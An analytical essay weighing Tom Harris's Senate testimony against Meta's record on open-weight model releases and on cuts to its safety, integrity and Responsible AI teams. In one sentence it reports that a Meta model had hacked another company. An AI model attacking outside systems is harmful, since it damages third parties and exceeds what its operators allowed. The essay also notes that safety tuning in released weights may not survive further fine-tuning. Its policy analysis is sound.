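Clegg's point that other people were releasing models anyway has become much stronger since 2023. In October, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that before two American releases that month, Chinese companies had released more than 20 open-weight models better than the best Western one. Meta's new model, Muse Spark Open, was one of the two American releases. Lambert estimated that it roughly halved the gap, but it remained behind Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, both released in the summer. Moonshot has since released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

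An American pause on open releases would not have stopped these Chinese companies. That weakens Harris's comparison with nuclear nonproliferation, at least as an argument for rules in one country. Groups that cannot train a model can now download a Chinese one that is better than any Meta has offered.

Harris's case for acting in 2023 still has some merit. Chinese developers may have learned something from Llama, and a pause then might have slowed open models, though there is no good way to tell how much. As long as a new American open model is weaker than the Chinese ones, releasing it adds less risk than it otherwise would, but it still isn't harmless.

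### Meta's releases since mid-2025

Meta became more guarded in July 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people, would bring new safety concerns, and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source." The same day, according to the transcript published by Meta (2025), he told investors that the company's thinking had not changed much, because it had never released everything. But he said some models were now too big for most outsiders to use, and sharing them might be "primarily helping competitors." He then mentioned safety as a further concern.

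Meta released the first model of its new Muse family in April 2026 without public weights. Unnamed sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that Meta planned to release open versions later, after checking that they did not add new levels of safety risk, but would keep some of its largest models proprietary. The Llama 4 models had fallen significantly behind rivals, and Llama now appears to be heading for retirement, according to The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision*.

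Meta resumed open releases on August 10 with Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a personal computer. It gave the model a "permissive" license, ABC News reported in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026). In an accompanying 6,500-word essay, Zuckerberg argued that powerful AI should be in everybody's hands. He told Axios, in *Zuckerberg* (2026), that centralization worried him more than any of the specific risks other people were discussing. Chan and Ortutay reported in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (2026) that the essay came out days after a Meta model had hacked another company.

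He also promised that Meta's independent board would approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether models met them. This goes beyond what Meta had in 2023, but a company's own board is a weaker check than the outside audits and regulator that Harris wants.

Meta also had business reasons for the return. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, suggested that Meta was trying to reassure investors and regain momentum after its recent models had fallen short. Openness would also set it apart from OpenAI and Anthropic and help it seek political support. These motives don't make Zuckerberg's argument about power wrong, but they are a reason to judge it separately from Meta's interest in it.

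Muse Spark Open, whose weights Meta published on October 15, is the largest model the company now releases openly. It has 816 billion parameters and can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers. Meta acknowledged in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that open weights "carry their own considerations." It gave the model extra safety training for that reason, and said the model met its thresholds for release on the most severe risks. Lambert thinks the model is probably a safety-tuned version of Muse Spark 1.2, and that the tuning lowered its score on an index of general ability by only about one point.

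That is a more direct response to Harris's criticism than anything Clegg said about Llama 2. But extra training of this kind is also stored in the weights, and Meta invites developers to tune the model further. Meta reports strong safeguards in its announcement but gives no results on how well they hold up after such tuning. It also recommends that developers add their own guardrails around the model, but someone planning to misuse it would leave them out.

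The license is stricter than Glimmer's. Lambert reported that companies earning more than $20 million a month need a separate agreement with Meta, and that everyone must agree to an acceptable use policy. He expects many users to ignore the terms and Meta to pursue only the worst violations.

European law has moved partway toward Harris's position that open models should get no exemption. Constantin (2026) explained in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that the EU's AI Act excuses genuinely open-source models from some duties, but not models classified as carrying systemic risk. When she wrote in September, Meta had just launched Muse Spark 1.3 and had not decided whether to release its weights. In October, Meta launched a stronger model, Muse Wonder, and kept it closed.

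Meta therefore releases capable models openly but keeps its best ones closed. Its most capable model is usually both the riskiest to release and the most valuable to keep, so it is unclear from this pattern whether safety or the wish to sell its best product matters more to the company. The clearest case of Meta delaying a release for safety is still the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2 in 2023.

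## What Harris said about Meta's safety teams, and Meta's reply

Harris prefers hosted models partly because the developer can watch for abuse and respond to it, work that requires staff. In September 2024, he testified under oath to senators that he had worked on Civic Integrity and Responsible AI at Meta, and that "today, those two safety teams do not exist." He also said that trust and safety teams, which limit abuse such as fraud, harassment and election interference, "have shrunk dramatically" across the industry over the previous two years.

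Harris's account of his own teams is accurate. But he gave no dates or staff numbers and did not say where his colleagues went, so a listener could easily have assumed there were two rounds of firings. Meta moved most of the remaining members of at least one team, Responsible AI, to other groups. Senator Blumenthal later remarked that all the witnesses had left their companies over concerns about safety. Harris did not respond to the remark, so it is unclear from the hearing why he left.

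### Closures, layoffs and transfers

Facebook reportedly dispersed the Civic Integrity team in December 2020, soon after the US presidential election. Harris stayed at the company until 2023, so he was well placed to see what replaced it. But the dispersal is not evidence that the industry's teams shrank when Harris said they did, because it happened almost two years before that period.

In September 2022, Meta closed its Responsible Innovation team, which Harris does not list among his own teams. According to Taylor (2022), in *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products*, about two dozen people, including engineers and ethics specialists, worked on the team and looked for ways new products might harm society. Meta said it remained committed to the team's goals. It expected to reassign most members but did not guarantee everyone a job. The company had just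 reported its first fall in revenue since going public, and Zuckerberg had warned that teams would shrink.

Meta then made much larger cuts, announcing more than 11,000 layoffs on November 9, 2022, and another 10,000 on March 14, 2023. Business Insider calculated that the two rounds amounted to about 24% of the 87,000 people Meta had employed at its peak. Zuckerberg admitted that he had mistimed a big increase in investment. The second round included people who worked on site security, privacy and integrity, according to a timeline by the watchdog group Media Matters.

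How many of the 21,000 worked on safety is much harder to find out. O'Sullivan and Lyngaas reported for CNN in July 2023, in *Meta cut election teams months before Threads launch, raising concerns for 2024*, that Meta had laid off "several members" of the team that countered disinformation in the 2022 midterms. The cuts fell harder on the specialists who checked election posts by hand, an unnamed source told CNN, and Meta was trying to compensate by more proactively detecting accounts that spread false election information. The Counter Extremism Project's *Big Tech Companies Cut Ethics And Safety Staff Following Section 230 Ruling* gives the only specific numbers, which are 200 content moderation jobs and at least 100 integrity jobs at Instagram. Together these would be about 1.4% of the 21,000, but they cover only two groups of staff, so the total is probably much higher.

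Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023. Most members moved to the generative AI product group, which Meta had set up that February, and the rest moved to AI infrastructure, according to Verdict's *Meta disbands responsible AI team*. Meta had already laid off some of the team earlier that year, according to TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team*. Spokesman Jon Carvill said Meta would "continue to prioritise and invest in safe and responsible AI development," and that the former members would keep supporting this work across the company, International Business Times UK's *Meta Splits Up Its Responsible AI Team* reported.

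Harris had probably been gone from Meta for at least five months by then. He had worked on the team, but he may have learned how it ended from the press or former colleagues.

The transfers could have helped or hurt safety. Margaret Mitchell, a former Google researcher who testified beside Harris, said companies like to tell senators that they have responsible AI teams but usually leave them out of critical decisions. People who work inside a product group might hear about its plans earlier and have more influence on them. But they would also answer to managers who want to launch the product, and nobody outside the group might be left to object. Carvill's assurance doesn't address this problem because he did not say who would have authority to delay a release.

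### The Free Press report

Blumenthal asked Harris whether trust and safety teams had shrunk at every company. Harris referred him to *Big Tech Backslide*, a report attached to his testimony, and called it the most comprehensive study he had seen. The report is by Free Press (2023), an advocacy group that campaigns for stricter social media moderation and is separate from the news site The Free Press.

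The report's most prominent number is 40,750 layoffs at Meta, Twitter and Alphabet, the parent company of Google and YouTube. It is roughly the sum of all layoffs at the three companies, not just layoffs of safety staff, with about 21,000 at Meta, 12,600 at Alphabet and 7,000 at Twitter. Many of the people laid off at Alphabet presumably had nothing to do with YouTube, and Free Press acknowledged that it could not tell which parts of the company were cut.

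Free Press estimated that "at least several thousand" of the jobs cut were critical to moderating content and enforcing the rules. If the true number was 5,000, that would be about an eighth of the total. It would still be a serious loss, but the report does not give the size of these teams before the cuts, so readers can't work out how much they shrank.

Nora Benavidez, who wrote the report, worked from company announcements and press coverage between November 2022 and November 2023 because, she explained, the companies disclosed too little for any other method. Harris therefore gave the Senate public reports and no internal figures from Meta. His one staffing number, that Elon Musk had let go of 81% of Twitter's staff, also came from the press and covered the whole company.

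Even for Twitter, the accounts of safety staff cuts are hard to reconcile. Free Press wrote that the company had removed its entire trust and safety team, while the Counter Extremism Project reported that it had laid off 15% of the team. They may have been describing different moments. Both accounts describe real cuts, but only the removal of the entire team would justify the word "dramatically."

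Harris told Blumenthal that the decline also involved companies abandoning their own rules. The evidence for this is better because rules are public, so it doesn't depend on guesses about headcount. Free Press counted 17 policies that the three companies dropped in a year. Meta, for example, stopped applying its ban on COVID-19 misinformation and let users opt out of its fact-checking program. People who think platforms removed too much speech would welcome some of these changes.

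William Saunders gave the senators a similar account of OpenAI. He had worked on its superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. He said that team no longer existed either, and that its leaders had resigned after struggling to get resources. This supports Harris's view that safety teams are fragile, although his team researched future AI rather than moderating a platform.

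### TikTok and the bear

Harris blames competition for the cuts. He argues that a company that restrains itself only makes room for a less responsible competitor. In his testimony, he gave the example of Facebook's "time well spent" policy of 2018, which showed people fewer viral videos and more posts from friends and family. TikTok then drew users with viral videos of its own, and he said Facebook and Instagram were then trying to win them back with Reels, which he called essentially the same videos.

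Harris was at the company in 2018, but he offered no figures on how many users it lost because of the change. TikTok might have grown quickly anyway, since it was good at picking videos people wanted to watch. The example also concerns what users see rather than how many people work on safety. It shows why a company might regret holding back, but it does little to explain why Meta laid people off in 2022, when its revenue had fallen and Zuckerberg thought it had expanded too fast.

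He then told Blumenthal a story that he said circulated in at least two of the biggest technology companies. In the story, tech companies are running from a bear, which stands for senators and other regulators, and the bear eats the slowest. The implication is that a company only needs to stay ahead of the worst one, and that any further spending on trust and safety is a waste. Harris gave the moral as "don't be the second slowest," which must have been a slip. He did not name the companies where the story circulated, so it isn't direct evidence about Meta.

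If the story is right, when one company's standards collapse, the others should relax theirs. Some of what happened after Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 fits this. Twitter reinstated Donald Trump's account that November, Meta announced in January 2023 that it would do the same, and YouTube followed in March. Free Press argued that Musk had made it easier for the other companies to relax their standards.

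The staff cuts are harder to attribute to Twitter's example. Meta had closed Responsible Innovation before Musk took over, and it announced its first mass layoff only five days after he cut half of Twitter's workforce. Meta could hardly have planned 11,000 layoffs in response in so little time. Twitter's example may have made Meta's second round of layoffs easier, but Meta had its own reasons for the first.

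Harris also named an exception, TikTok, and warned Blumenthal that he would not like it. He said the company had "made strides forward" and was hiring many of the people other companies had let go. He said he had observed this personally, whereas most of his account rests on published reports. Free Press agreed that TikTok had avoided mass layoffs and had kept or strengthened its policies, but judged that it still enforced them poorly.

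TikTok's hiring seems to contradict Harris's account of 2018, in which it was the less responsible company, but the story of the bear explains it better. Many politicians wanted to restrict TikTok because of its Chinese ownership, so it had the most to fear from regulators. Free Press noted that it tightened its rules just before its chief executive appeared before Congress in March 2023. If the threat of regulation made TikTok hire, that supports Harris's view that companies need binding rules. The hiring may not have lasted, though. Nation.Cymru reported that TikTok has since put more than 400 jobs at risk in London as it reorganizes its trust and safety work and relies more on AI.

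### Careers and promises

Harris gave a more convincing explanation when Blumenthal asked whether companies reward employees for safety work. Harris said that soon after he joined Civic Integrity, an acquaintance told him the work sounded interesting but that he would never join such a team himself, because "you can never show impact." If the team succeeds, something bad doesn't happen, and that is hard to put in a performance review. Harris had also heard of people being asked to show that they had reduced the number of public relations emergencies.

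This is only an anecdote, but Harris spent years managing people who did this work, and he heard versions of the complaint throughout the industry. Mitchell agreed from her own experience, adding that people who focus on safety get fewer promotions and so rarely become the leaders who set a company's priorities. This would make safety teams easy to cut when money is short, even at a company that wasn't trying to copy Twitter. It also fits a remark Free Press attributed to Meta, that safety is a "cost center" and not a growth center.

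Harris distrusts public promises for similar reasons. He saw little clear progress on the commitments AI companies made to the White House in 2023, or on their later accord about deceptive AI in elections. He said several companies had signed principles against the use of child sexual abuse material in AI, yet copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 stayed online.

Harris also quoted ten chief executives, including Zuckerberg, who had called for regulation or welcomed it. In his experience, their lobbyists arrived at the last minute to change each "shall" in a bill to "may," which made compliance voluntary. He had seen this happen while working on California's deepfake bills after he left Meta, and he did not accuse Meta in particular.

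### Meta's 40,000 people

Nick Clegg testified to the Senate Intelligence Committee the day after Harris's hearing. He did not mention Harris but gave Meta's usual answer to this kind of criticism. In *Testimony of Nick Clegg* (2024), he said that around 40,000 people worked on the company's "overall safety and security" and that it had invested more than $20 billion in the area since 2016. He claimed that no other technology company did or invested more to protect elections.

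These figures show that Meta still had a very large safety operation, which someone who heard only Harris's testimony might not have guessed. They are much weaker evidence about whether it had shrunk. The $20 billion is a running total, so it would keep rising even if Meta halved its annual safety budget. It averages about $2.3 billion a year from the start of 2016, but Clegg did not break it down.

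He gave no earlier headcount for comparison either. Chris Yiu of Meta told British lawmakers in February 2025 that 40,000 people worked on trust and safety, according to the UK Parliament transcript. The mass layoffs had happened almost two years earlier, so the two statements suggest only that the number had been fairly stable since.

The 40,000 must also include many contractors. If Meta had hired nobody after cutting 21,000 jobs from its peak of 87,000, it would have had about 66,000 employees, and without contractors, three-fifths of them would have had to work on safety. About 15,000 of the 40,000 are probably content moderators, a figure the campaign group Foxglove (2025) took from Meta's earlier comments. Moderators apply the rules to individual posts, while teams like Harris's studied how people abused the platforms and what the rules should be.

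A count that mixes these jobs would barely change if Meta closed a specialist team. The two dozen people in Responsible Innovation equal 0.06% of 40,000, so Meta could close ten such teams and still report "around 40,000." Harris and Clegg could therefore both be right, and Meta could have kept most of its moderators while losing the people best able to spot a new kind of harm. Checking this would require yearly counts for each type of work, with employees and contractors listed separately.

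On October 24, 2024, Rachel Curran, Meta's head of public policy in Canada, cited the 40,000 and said she did not know how many of them were in the country. Canadian lawmaker Iqra Khalid then asked how Meta could justify cutting 21,000 jobs, including some in trust and safety, in a year with so many elections. According to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #135 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*, Curran replied that Meta had the largest fact-checking network of any online platform, with more than 90 organizations. She did not mention the cuts, and Khalid moved on to another company.

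Lindsay Hundley, who leads Meta's work on threat intelligence, told the same committee that Meta had disabled nearly two billion fake accounts that year and had found over 99% of them itself (House of Commons of Canada, *Evidence*, 2024). Results are more informative than headcount, and these suggest that much of the detection was automated. But the percentage covers only the accounts Meta caught. Outsiders would learn more from estimates of how much abuse users still encountered, made in the same way before and after the layoffs.

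Curran's defense did not hold up for long. In January 2025, less than three months after Meta had cited its fact-checking program as a safeguard, Zuckerberg turned against fact-checkers and announced that Meta would replace them in the United States with Community Notes, in which users add corrections to each other's posts. Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech* quoted a Cornell Tech researcher who objected that much of what fact-checkers flagged was probably spammy clickbait rather than politics.

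### Software in place of reviewers

Meta cut more safety-related staff in October 2025. While laying off about 600 people in its AI division, it also laid off staff who monitored risks to users' privacy, according to Inshorts' *Meta layoffs include staff overseeing user privacy risks*, which summarized a *New York Times* report. Meta planned to rely more on automated systems, instead of people, to audit privacy and other risks. Critics worried that software would miss subtleties in data protection.

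Automation can be a good reason to employ fewer people, because software can check routine product changes quickly and consistently. It is probably less reliable when a product is new and nobody has worked out how it could go wrong. Responsible Innovation existed to study that problem. The October cuts are therefore more worrying if Meta also removed people who reviewed unfamiliar products, but the public reports don't include that detail.

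Meta has continued to emphasize technology. After a hearing in March 2026, Meta (2026) told a committee of British lawmakers that it was still investing in safety and security, including "more advanced technology for content enforcement" and wider protections for teenagers. In May it began laying off 10% of its staff to offset the cost of AI and planned to move another 7,000 people into AI-focused jobs, according to Semafor's *Meta begins layoffs amid rising AI angst*. As in 2022 and 2023, it is unclear from the company-wide total how many of those laid off had worked on safety.
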